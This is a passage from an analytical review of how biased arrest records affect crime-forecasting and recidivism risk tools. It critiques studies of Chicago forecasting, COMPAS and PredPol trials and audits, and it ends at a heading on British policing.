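For the journal version, the researchers therefore looked in the raw records for evidence that did not come from the simulation. They first used the rise in crime that happens every summer. Between February and June or August, crime went up by a broadly similar percentage in rich and poor communities, much like the uniform increase in the simulation. Over the same months, in records from 2014 to 2017, arrests per reported crime rose in the wealthier communities, relative to the city-wide average, and fell in the others.

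This is better evidence than the simulation because the crimes were real and the researchers measured arrests per crime. But they plotted how each group's change differed from the average change. When one group is above the average, another must be below it, even if arrests per crime rose everywhere. The comparison suggests that wealthy communities did better on this measure than poor ones in summer, but it doesn't show that arrests per crime fell in poor communities.

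The mix of crimes may also change with the season. Chicago's wealthiest communities include the Loop, the downtown business district, where recorded thefts include shoplifting. If summer brings more shoppers and store guards detain more thieves, arrests per theft will rise there without any extra police. In poorer areas, a summer rise in violence might consist largely of hard-to-solve cases. Comparing the same type of offence in both seasons would help separate these effects from a change in policing.

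In the second check, the researchers looked for signs of officers moving between neighbouring communities. For each of Chicago's 77 official community areas, they compared the daily change in arrests with the change a day later in poorer neighbouring communities. The correlation was more strongly negative for wealthy communities, so a rise in arrests there tended to come before a fall in a poorer community next door.

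Shared rises and falls in arrests could produce much of this. Suppose arrests jump in two neighbouring communities on a hot Saturday and return to normal on Sunday. Saturday's rise in the richer community then comes before Sunday's fall in the poorer one, although no officer has moved between them. The method may also exaggerate the contrast between rich and poor communities. For each community, the researchers kept only the lowest correlation with any neighbour, and they appear to have considered only poorer neighbours. A rich community usually has more such neighbours than a poor one, so it has more chances of getting a low correlation by luck.

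Another result gives the researchers' explanation better support. Among the wealthier communities, the negative correlation was stronger when the neighbours were poorer. But this is still a correlation between arrest counts, and it would be more convincing if the researchers had first removed the effects of citywide influences such as weather and weekends.

### Seven more cities, but no arrests

The preprint also covers Atlanta, Austin, Detroit, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and San Francisco, and the journal version adds Portland, Oregon. The model forecast crime about as well in these cities as in Chicago. However, the researchers had no arrest data for these other cities, so they could not repeat the main test there.

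Rotaru and colleagues looked at predicted crime instead. When they raised either type of crime by 5% to 10% in the model, it predicted fewer crimes a week later, more often in poorer neighbourhoods. They suggest that police had moved from those neighbourhoods to richer ones, and that fewer crimes were then recorded.

This conflicts with their reason for choosing these crimes. If the public reports most burglaries and assaults whether or not the police are nearby, moving officers should not reduce reports much. Li and colleagues had explained a similar fall in Chicago differently, saying that crime tends to return to a stable level after a disturbance. The model may also tend to predict a fall whenever somebody adds crimes at random. Results from the other cities show that the model behaves consistently, but they provide little evidence about the police.

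News coverage left out this distinction. Jany (2022), in *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities*, reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that the work had "revealed inferior police protection in poorer neighborhoods" in eight cities, including Los Angeles, although the researchers had modelled only crimes there.

### Too little enforcement and too much

The Chicago researchers did not know where the police were, which they list as a limitation. They inferred a shift of officers from a change in arrests, whereas the smartphone study described earlier estimated police presence directly. Arrests per report can also fall because detectives in a busy district have too many cases or because witnesses are unwilling to help, a possible reason for the arrest gaps for violent crime discussed earlier.

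Even if the researchers are right about Chicago, their finding is compatible with most complaints of over-policing. A poor neighbourhood can have more officers than a rich one on an ordinary day and still lose some of them when crime rises. The study also cannot test for excessive drug enforcement, because it leaves out drug offences. *Watching the Watchers*, a post by one of the researchers, mentions complaints from disadvantaged communities about being both "over-policed and under-protected". An academic interviewed by Ziosi and Pruss likewise described such communities as over- and under-policed at the same time.

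The researchers warn that it would be a misinterpretation to treat the result as a reason to send more police into Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and that doing so could lead to over-policing and a harmful feedback loop. The warning is sensible, but if poor areas suffer because police leave when crime rises, as they suggest, keeping more police there is an obvious remedy. Their recommendation to allocate resources according to need could mean the same thing in practice. Chattopadhyay does say that police departments should not use the forecasts to "swarm neighborhoods".

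Papachristos (2022) shares the concern about misuse in *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, a commentary in the same journal. Papachristos accepts that the new tool can predict crime more accurately, but argues that researchers need to take care that their findings don't do more harm than good.

### What the model's design cannot fix

*Watching the Watchers* argues that the model is fairer than older tools because nobody chose its inputs by hand. It contrasts the model with Chicago's former list of likely perpetrators and victims of violence, which used factors such as a person's arrest history. Removing hand-picked inputs may prevent some algorithmic bias by giving developers fewer chances to build in their own assumptions. But developers still decide which crimes to count, how large to make the tiles and which tiles with few recorded crimes to drop.

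It does nothing about bias already in the records, as the post concedes. The researchers tried to limit this bias by using serious violent crimes and incidents that officers did not initiate. They still doubt, in a passage quoted by Ziosi and Pruss, that "scrubbing or clever statistical controls" can reliably remove it, and critics of older crime-prediction models share that doubt.

The study's proposal to use prediction for auditing has the same problem. For example, if people in poor neighbourhoods report more minor incidents in summer, arrests per report could fall even though police behave as before. A more accurate forecasting model would not help, because it would also predict the changed reports more accurately.

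The crime data are public and the code is open source, so other researchers can rerun the simulation. They could begin by adding matching arrests along with the imaginary crimes, or by checking whether the model predicts fewer arrests per crime rather than just fewer arrests. Ziosi and Pruss examined how people in Chicago interpreted the result but did not re-test it. They note that no police department had deployed the tool by the time of their study. The most direct test would compare officers' locations with crime reports from the same days, to see whether patrols leave poor districts when crime rises in rich ones.

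## Re-analyses of risk scores trained on arrests

The best-known dispute about bias in risk assessment instruments began in 2016, when reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit US newsroom, tested COMPAS on defendants from Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later court records. It counted a person as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism.

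| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No re-arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Share of these with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Re-arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Share of these with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Medium or high score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Share of these with a re-arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had a higher error rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was right about equally often for both groups, which is roughly what calibration requires. ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

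Both sides had their figures right, and simple algebra connects them:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the group's re-arrest rate, v is the share of people with a medium or high score who are re-arrested, and m is the false negative rate. The re-arrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If two groups have the same v but different p, their false positive and false negative rates can't both match unless the tool makes no mistakes.

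Neither side's test could reveal enforcement bias, because both relied on re-arrests. If police had caught every Black defendant who reoffended but missed 296 of the white ones, the two groups would have reoffended equally often, but every number in the table would be the same.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied a two-year cutoff to people without a re-arrest but not to people with one. Correcting this lowered the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and hardly changed the error rates. Barenstein could make the correction because the files included the dates, but checking dates cannot reveal offences that nobody recorded.

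Later work has mostly kept the same outcome measure. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that studies of these tools often measure the outcome as re-arrest or a new conviction, and that biased data can distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examines how long COMPAS defendants took to reoffend and reports no racial disparity within risk groups over short follow-up periods. It suggests that housing, employment and social support may affect recidivism over time. Uneven policing might produce a similar pattern, since a group that police watch more closely will accumulate extra re-arrests as the follow-up lengthens.

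### The same arrests, but not the same offending

Developers often defend these tools by saying that they ignore race. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes the usual standard, which is that two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record should get the same prediction. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Miri Zilka, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues examined what that standard misses.

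The researchers scored 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, on four tools with public formulas. Two are scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial. One predicts any new arrest, and the other predicts an arrest for a violent crime. The other two tools were Virginia's pretrial instrument (VPRAI) and a British reconviction scale (OGRS3). The researchers could not include COMPAS because its formula is secret.

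The researchers first compared Black and White people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average gap in scores was small. They then estimated how many offences were missing from the records and compared people with similar estimated offending, rather than similar arrests.

To estimate the missing offences, they divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate, which they took from the drug-use and victim surveys mentioned earlier. But some of those offences belong to people who have never had an arrest and so are not in the court data. The researchers allowed for this with a parameter, λ:

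hidden offences = λ × (arrests / arrest rate) − arrests

For example, if a group has 100 arrests and police catch 5% of its offences, it committed 2,000 offences. If people with an arrest record committed all of them, λ is 1 and 1,900 offences are missing from their records. If they committed half, λ is 0.5 and 900 are missing.

A program then distributed the hidden offences at random among people of the same race, sex and age group. People with more arrests for an offence had a higher chance of receiving hidden ones, and a second parameter, ω, set how much higher. The main results use a value of 1 for both parameters. They give the average amount by which Black people scored higher, as a percentage of each tool's range:

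| Tool | People matched on arrests | People matched on estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| OGRS3 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| VPRAI | 2.8% | 10.7% |

On the score for any new arrest, which runs from 1 to 6, the gap grew from about 0.06 of a point to 0.36. If the estimates are right, the same score reflects less past offending when the person is Black. Drug and drink-driving arrests are a likely cause. Even the score for violent arrests adds points for any earlier conviction or pending charge, which may be for drugs.

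### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Zilka and colleagues repeated the analysis with λ between 0.3 and 1 and ω between 1 and 10. The gap between Black and White people remained, and its size depended more on the tool than on either parameter. The gap was slightly smaller when they estimated λ from data. But for offences other than drugs and drink-driving, they had to estimate λ from how often people were arrested again, which reintroduces the original problem of relying on arrest data.

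National surveys may also be a poor guide to policing in Harris County. The results for Hispanic people show how much the inputs matter. Matching on estimated offending did not produce a similar increase in the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people, but the victim survey had too few cases to estimate arrest rates for Hispanic people. The researchers used the rates for White people instead, which assumes that the two groups have the same arrest rates for violence and property crime.

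The method may also create part of the gap. The scores depend on arrests, and assigning hidden offences at random makes the simulated record an imprecise guide to a person's arrests. If Black people in the sample had more arrests on average, a Black person and a White person with the same simulated total would tend to differ in actual arrests, because each would tend to be closer to their own group's average. Some gap would therefore appear even if police caught both groups equally often.

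Setting the two groups' arrest rates equal would measure this effect, but Zilka and colleagues tested only larger differences. When they doubled the arrest rates for Black people, the VPRAI gap rose only from 10.7% to 11.3%, which suggests that something besides the difference in arrest rates contributes to it. But a higher ω, which ties hidden offences more closely to arrests and should reduce the blur, changed the results little. The study gives good reason to think that matching on arrests can hide a bias, though its estimates of the size of that bias are much less certain.

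### A gap in scores, not in recidivism

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, return to COMPAS and try to separate the bias in its data from the bias that a model adds. This would be close to separating enforcement bias from algorithmic bias in the narrow sense. They used three methods to estimate the effect of race:

- FACE gives people different weights until the Black and non-Black groups have similar recorded features, such as age.
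- FACT pairs people with similar features and discards those without a match. They ran three versions of it.
- A causal forest repeatedly splits the data into small groups of similar people and compares Black and non-Black people within each.

The estimates were 0.19 for FACE, 0.12 to 0.18 for FACT and 0.12 for the causal forest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise them as a bias of 12% to 19%, but they describe this bias in one passage as the amount by which Black people's risk scores exceed those of similar people, and in another as a gap in recidivism rates.

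The appendix supports the first description. The outcome they analysed is the COMPAS score, and their list of variables has no column for recidivism. They also acknowledge that this dataset cannot show who reoffended. The 12–19% is therefore a gap in scores and does not directly measure how often anyone reoffended or was re-arrested.

Even the percentage is doubtful, because it is unclear which scale the estimates use. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, but according to the appendix, the researchers reduced them to two classes for classification tasks. If the estimates refer to those classes, Black people were 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated high-risk. If they refer to the ten-point score, the gap is less than a fifth of a point. The standard errors, at about 0.015, seem too large for a two-class outcome with 60,789 rows, so the estimates may refer to the ten-point score.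 The rows also mix three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. The controls they list include sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and a recommended supervision level, which presumably depends on the COMPAS score itself. They do not include the number of prior arrests, the current charge, income or home address. So the estimates do not compare Black and non-Black people with the same arrest record, and some of the gap may reflect different numbers of arrests.

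Adding prior arrests would not have solved the problem. The gap mixes the effects of unequal arrest and unequal offending when prior arrests are left out, but including them means assuming that the arrest record is a fair account of the past, which hides any enforcement bias in it. The small gaps that Zilka and colleagues found after matching on arrests illustrate this. Causal methods can balance only recorded features, and researchers cannot separate detection from conduct using the records alone.

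Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede in a footnote that "reliable quantitative data on who commits crimes does not exist". They still see a strong indication that biased arrests cause the gap, partly because another study found a racial gap of about 11% in how often courts hold people before trial. But courts decide whom to detain, so a similar percentage there is weak evidence of how many offences lead to arrest.

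### What the amplification compares

To measure how much bias a model adds, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the same data. COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk 2.07 times as often as everyone else, and the regression increased that ratio to 2.66. They express this as a fall in a fairness ratio from 0.48 to 0.37, where 1 means equal treatment, and calculate that the model amplified the bias by 20.58%.

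They call the original data COMPAS's "training dataset", but it consists of scores that COMPAS had already produced. Their regression therefore learned to imitate COMPAS, and the comparison shows that the imitation was more skewed than COMPAS's own scores. Testing whether COMPAS is more skewed than the arrest records behind it would require the data Northpointe used to build the tool.

They also make an arithmetic error when they divide up the result. They attribute 20.58% of the regression's bias to the model and the rest to the data, but 20.58% is the increase relative to the bias in the data. The model's part is about 17% of the regression's total bias.

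The amplification may still be algorithmic bias in the narrow sense. Suppose COMPAS rated 55% of the people in one neighbourhood high-risk and 45% in another, and a model predicts these ratings from neighbourhood alone. If it must assign each person the more likely class, it will rate everyone in the first neighbourhood high-risk and no one in the second, which turns a ten-point difference into a hundred-point one without any change in the data. A developer could avoid this by reporting the probabilities, 55% and 45%, instead of assigning classes.

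### Fairness constraints on arrest-based scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then tested whether fairness constraints make predictions less accurate. They used a second dataset, which records re-arrests within two years and has been corrected for the error Barenstein found. The constraints were demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to be rated low-risk, and equalized odds, which requires each group to have the same error rates. For each constraint, they trained many candidate models and compared the most accurate one with one that better satisfied the constraint.

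They published counts for 1,244 people, 441 of whom had a re-arrest. The percentages below follow from those counts:

| | Parity: before | Parity: after | Equalized odds: before | Equalized odds: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people rated high-risk | 35% | 2% | 48% | 25% |
| Others rated high-risk | 13% | 1% | 22% | 10% |
| Correct predictions, Black people | 73% | 59% | 75% | 74% |
| Correct predictions, others | 76% | 72% | 78% | 78% |
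| Re-arrested people rated low-risk | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |

The parity model treats the groups equally by rating almost everybody low-risk. A rule that rated everybody low-risk would have been correct for 58% of Black people and 71% of others, so the model is barely better than no prediction. A court might prefer that outcome, but it isn't evidence that the constraint has repaired the scores.

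The result for equalized odds is more favourable to their argument. Accuracy hardly changed, and the number of people wrongly rated high-risk fell from 141 to 39. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research by Emily Black and others, who argue that a developer can almost always find several equally accurate models and should look for the least discriminatory one. However, 110 more re-arrested people received a low-risk rating. The error rates also remained unequal, with the model giving a low-risk rating to 51% of re-arrested Black people and 72% of other re-arrested people.

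Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such errors matter less than they seem to, because they are errors in predicting arrest, not offending. Whether this is right depends on what is wrong with the arrests. If police catch too few white offenders, some people without a re-arrest did reoffend. But the people who were re-arrested still committed their offences, so a low-risk rating for them is wrong whether the measure is arrest or offending. The argument works better for wrongful arrests, or for a court that cares only about violence, since many re-arrests are for minor offences.

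They accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and say that it doesn't reduce public safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests. That condition is reasonable, but their data can't show whether any of these models meets it. An estimate of the bias would have to come from outside the arrest records. The earlier figures for marijuana and robbery suggest that it would also have to be specific to the offence.

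### When more information makes a score worse

Besides constraining a model's output, a developer can change its inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show why including every available input can fail when the label is biased, using a person's neighbourhood as their main example. Developers are usually advised to include everything, on the assumption that inputs that don't help will have no effect on the model's predictions.

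Imagine two men who each had four arrests last year. Police catch one offence in five in the first man's neighbourhood and one in twenty in the second man's. Suppose also that each man's offending next year will move halfway from its past level to the average, which is 40 offences in both neighbourhoods.

| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 4 | 4 |
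| Offences last year | 20 | 80 |
| Offences next year | 30 | 60 |
| Arrests next year | 6 | 3 |

A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, but if a judge reads its score as the risk of offending, it ranks the men in the wrong order. A model that uses only their arrests gives them the same score, which is still wrong but less so.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general condition. A developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, higher values of it go with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. The proof of this simple form assumes that the input has a linear effect on the prediction. If the errors in the label are random noise, the usual advice to include more information holds.

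A developer can check only half of the condition, because arrest records show whether the neighbourhood is associated with more arrests but not whether it is associated with less offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and prior arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. The smaller model predicted it better when they assumed that people in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. The larger model did better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

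In medicine, some US health systems use predicted costs to choose patients for extra care, although costs understate the needs of people with poor access to treatment. Researchers with data on both costs and later illness trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 inputs and another on 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. The researchers could confirm this improvement because their data included a measure of the true outcome, illness.

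As with race, knowing the neighbourhood helps a model discount arrests only if the label is accurate. Some prison risk tools already use police intelligence files, which carry a similar risk. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* warns that these files can add to the racial bias in arrest data.

### What a developer can repair

A developer can remove some distortions with the arrest records alone. Reporting probabilities avoids the exaggeration caused by sorting people into two classes, and searching among equally accurate models may find one that wrongly flags fewer people. Both methods change the algorithm, and a developer can measure their effects using recorded outcomes.

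Correcting for unequal arrest is harder. Zilka and colleagues recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences that police detect unevenly, such as drug possession, and testing each tool against local enforcement patterns. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that some data, such as drug arrests, are too skewed to use at all. Leaving out drug arrests requires only a judgement about the direction of the bias, and the outside evidence on drugs is fairly strong. To decide how much less weight to give an arrest, one must also estimate the size of the bias, which may differ between cities.

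Dropping a misleading input also only partly fixes the problem. In the example of the two men, removing the neighbourhood gives them equal scores, although one will commit twice as many offences as the other. The enforcement bias remains in their prior arrests, which almost every tool relies on.

When the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model could show which inputs help. For criminal justice, Zilka and colleagues want long-term studies that follow both offending and arrests. They note that estimating ω, the link between a person's arrests and their hidden offences, would take such a study of a large adult population.

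## Field trials and audits of crime-prediction tools in use

Many police forces have bought crime-prediction software, so researchers can study real patrols as well as simulated ones. They can ask whether the software changes whom police would otherwise arrest, and whether the records it uses were already skewed. These questions need different evidence. A tool might rely on skewed records without changing arrests if it sends officers to the same over-policed streets that commanders would have chosen anyway.

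### Software against analysts in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) tested PredPol's method in a randomised trial in three of its divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a police analyst separately mapped 20 boxes in the division, each 500 by 500 feet, where they predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. A random draw decided which map officers received. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time and did not know whether the software or an analyst had chosen them.

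*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on 249 days with the software's map and 261 days with the analyst's. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two sets of days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). A p-value of 0.70 means that if the software made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 70% of the time.

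That is weaker than evidence of no effect. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, which would have shown how large a difference the trial could have missed. As a rough guide, suppose officers made 200 arrests in the analysts' boxes and 400 in the software's, and half of the people arrested in the analysts' boxes were Latino. The Latino share in the software's boxes would have to differ by 8 or 9 percentage points to be statistically significant on a standard test. The researchers' conclusion that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests" is therefore too strong.

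Total arrests hardly changed in two divisions and may have fallen slightly in the third, Southwest. But officers made about twice as many arrests inside the software's boxes as inside the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues think this is because the software found places with more crime, and they compared arrests with reported crimes to check:

| Arrests per reported crime | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
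|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' boxes | 14.9% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Software's boxes | 8.5% | 5.6% | 10.7% |

Only the Foothill difference is statistically significant, and there the rate was lower in the software's boxes. This supports the researchers' explanation, but they could have tested it more directly. Since both maps existed every day, they could have counted arrests in the software's boxes on days when officers carried the analyst's map, a comparison they do not report. A count similar to that on days when officers carried the software's map would suggest that these were just busy places, while a lower count would suggest that the map itself led to arrests.

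The trial also could not detect some kinds of change. Each map had 20 boxes per division, so neither map could move patrols between divisions. The researchers counted arrests for all offences together, which could hide a rise in arrests for minor ones. They also had no data on stops or searches, although only about 1.6% of LAPD officers' contacts with the public lead to an arrest.

The main limitation for studying enforcement bias is that both maps drew on police records. The software learned from reported crimes, and the analysts used whatever data and intelligence their division had. If the records showed twice as many burglaries in one neighbourhood as in another when the true numbers were equal, both maps would be skewed towards the first neighbourhood, and the trial could find no difference between them. The random draw makes the two sets of days comparable, but it does not correct errors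 in the records. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot show whether arrests are biased. They add that there may be reason for pessimism if a force uses such software to forecast arrests, or offences where officers have a lot of discretion.

### Boxes that police received and boxes they did not

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) makes a comparison much like the one missing from the Los Angeles study. It uses data from an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where police received PredPol boxes for each shift. On November 20, 2019, the police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the list of crimes PredPol forecast, which changed the boxes. PredPol kept generating boxes from the old list but didn't send them to officers. Jabri compared the old-list boxes from before the change, when officers received them, with those from after it, adjusting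 for past crime, trends in each district and overlap with the new boxes.

The table gives the results per 1,000 boxes per shift:

| | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending boxes to police |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, and Jabri found no sign that it moved to neighbouring boxes. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no fall to a fall of 5.8. The rise in traffic incidents is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

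These results suggest that the simulations described earlier are incomplete, because in them patrols add records but never prevent crime. This jurisdiction fed both serious crimes and shots-fired calls into the software, so a fall in serious crime would lower the next forecast for a box, while a rise in shots-fired calls would raise it. It did not feed in traffic incidents. Including them would probably strengthen the feedback loop, because officers find most traffic offences themselves. In Los Angeles, too, reported crime fell as officers spent more time in the software's boxes. The average fall was 7.4% at the typical amount of patrol.

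Jabri also estimated how many people of each race police would have arrested without the boxes. Across the boxes and the eight squares around each, arrests for serious violence fell by 68% for white people and rose by 24% for Black people. The rise could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.019). That difference was less clear inside the boxes alone (p = 0.085). Arrests in traffic incidents also rose disproportionately for Black people (p = 0.047). There was no significant racial difference for serious property crime arrests.

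Jabri considers this consistent with officers enforcing the law more unevenly inside the boxes. The evidence is suggestive at best. Without the boxes, police would have made only about one or two arrests of Black people for serious violence per 1,000 boxes per shift, and when a researcher runs several tests, one or two results may look significant by chance. Jabri also had no independent measure of offending, so the patrols may instead have deterred more white offenders than Black ones. The police kept no data on where officers went, so Jabri infers from the extra shots-fired calls that they patrolled the boxes.

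The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. In Los Angeles, officers had a map of hot spots every day, and the only difference was whether software or an analyst produced it. Jabri compared places on the map with similar places off it. Sending officers to hot spots could widen the racial gap in arrests whichever way the map is made. If so, a trial that compares the two kinds of map would not detect the effect, and replacing the software with an analyst would not prevent it.

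### Where the predictions fell

In 2021 The Markup, a US newsroom that investigates technology, and the technology site Gizmodo published an audit of PredPol's actual predictions. The reporters had found predictions on an unsecured server, through links on an LAPD web page, and analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 US cities and counties from February 2018 to January 2021.

The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, and compared the most and least targeted 5% of areas with the whole jurisdiction. The table shows in how many of the 38 jurisdictions each group made up a larger share of residents in those areas than in the jurisdiction overall. The reporters treat the table's counts as minimums because census estimates for small areas are uncertain.

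| | Most-targeted areas | Least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Households with incomes below $45,000 were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. The pattern was common but not very strong. Within a typical jurisdiction, the correlation between the number of predictions and the white share of residents was −0.26, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The trend did not hold in ten places. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for instance, many predictions fell on car parks and sports fields in affluent white neighbourhoods.

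PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, answered that the software had no demographic data, and that some areas received more boxes because their residents were "reporting crimes at a higher rate". That could mean residents suffered more crime or that they reported a larger share of it. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found in 2012 that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to go to the police than white and better-off victims. If the same was true in these cities, PredPol would have overestimated crime in poorer and non-white neighbourhoods even if police had recorded every report correctly.

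The audit is good evidence about who would have borne the burden of extra patrols. It cannot show whether the targeted neighbourhoods had more crime, or how much of the targeting was excessive, because the reporters compared predictions with population and had no figures for true crime. It also doesn't show where officers went in response to the predictions. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, but the arrest rate in a predicted area was the same on days with a prediction as on days without one.

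The reporters found that police had not always followed PredPol's policy of excluding drug crime. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences. MacDonald replied that PredPol advises agencies against predicting drug crime but leaves the choice to them.

The Markup also describes a 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. He would be right if the recorded differences in crime were real. If they came from uneven recording, as in World A, the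 adjustment might have corrected an error, and the forecasts would have appeared less accurate partly because they were tested against skewed records.

### Tools built on records of unlawful policing

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) focused on police records rather than forecasts. It covered 13 US jurisdictions where courts or government investigators had documented corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, it found evidence that police had used predictive tools with data from the same period.

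"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" uses the term "dirty data" for records skewed by uneven detection, serious crimes that officers recorded as minor ones, and arrests in which officers planted the evidence. Dividing arrests by a detection rate can adjust for uneven detection, but it cannot remove arrests for crimes that never happened.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to identify likely perpetrators and victims of violence. It scored people partly on their arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, and police were using it while federal investigators were documenting unconstitutional force and false reports by officers. By 2017, 56% of the city's Black men under 30 had a score. More than a third of the people on the list had no record of an arrest or of being a victim, and almost 70% of that group were rated high-risk. Skewed arrest records cannot directly explain their scores, so the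 list may also have had flaws in its design.

The other two cases that Richardson and colleagues describe in detail are less direct. From 2012 to 2018, New Orleans used software from the data company Palantir, and its inputs included the cards on which officers noted street encounters. The US Department of Justice had found unlawful stops, searches and arrests there between 2005 and 2011. The software picked out mostly young Black men as victims and perpetrators of violence, the same group that police had targeted, but Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other explanations. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they found no evidence that the sheriff's office used a predictive tool, but they are concerned that four cities in the county used such tools and may have used the sheriff's data.

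This is good evidence that police departments fed tainted records into some of these tools, or could have, but it does not show how much those records changed the predictions. To measure that, someone would have to retrain a tool without the suspect records and compare the results.

Richardson and colleagues also observe that courts order police to change their conduct but seldom deal with the records produced by the old conduct. Reforming enforcement may therefore not correct a tool straight away. PredPol's method typically used about a year of data, so old records would drop out after that, but in tools that score individuals, a person's arrest history can affect their score for much longer.

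The vendor HunchLab, a rival of PredPol, used the phrase "enforcement bias" in a 2017 guide, four years before it appeared in the Chicago preprint. For minor offences against public order, HunchLab preferred to use calls from the public, which it considered free of that bias. Richardson and colleagues reply that callers can be biased too, for example when they report Black people who are doing nothing wrong, and that officers still decide whether to record a crime. They also note that the LAPD misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. That period overlaps with the randomised trial, although the software in the trial forecast burglary and car crime rather than assault.

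### What happened to PredPol

Of the 13 police agencies that answered The Markup's questions about PredPol, 11 had stopped using the software. Most of those that explained why said it was not useful, and only one of the 13, in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about racial and economic disparities. The LAPD dropped PredPol in 2020. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that the department's inspector general had found too little data to tell whether the software reduced crime. It also describes a randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime.

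The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested PredPol's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey. Officers there had visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences, so the software had little chance to affect policing in the city. Of the remaining predictions, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type during the shift, a success rate below 0.5%. The low rate partly reflects the number of predictions. The software made about 80 a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most would have failed even with perfect foresight. A fairer test would compare the software with an analyst who chose the same number of locations.

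The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 because, it said, people had begun to use "predictive policing" for things it did not do, such as facial recognition. It closed at the end of 2023, and its customers moved to SoundThinking, which sells a gunshot-detection system and had bought HunchLab in 2018. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

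Companies still sell software that directs police patrols, but under other names. SoundThinking (2025) announced that the number of customers for its patrol software, ResourceRouter, more than doubled in 2024. The announcement promotes the software as a way to cope with staff shortages and includes no figures on which neighbourhoods receive the patrols.

### Risk scores in British policing

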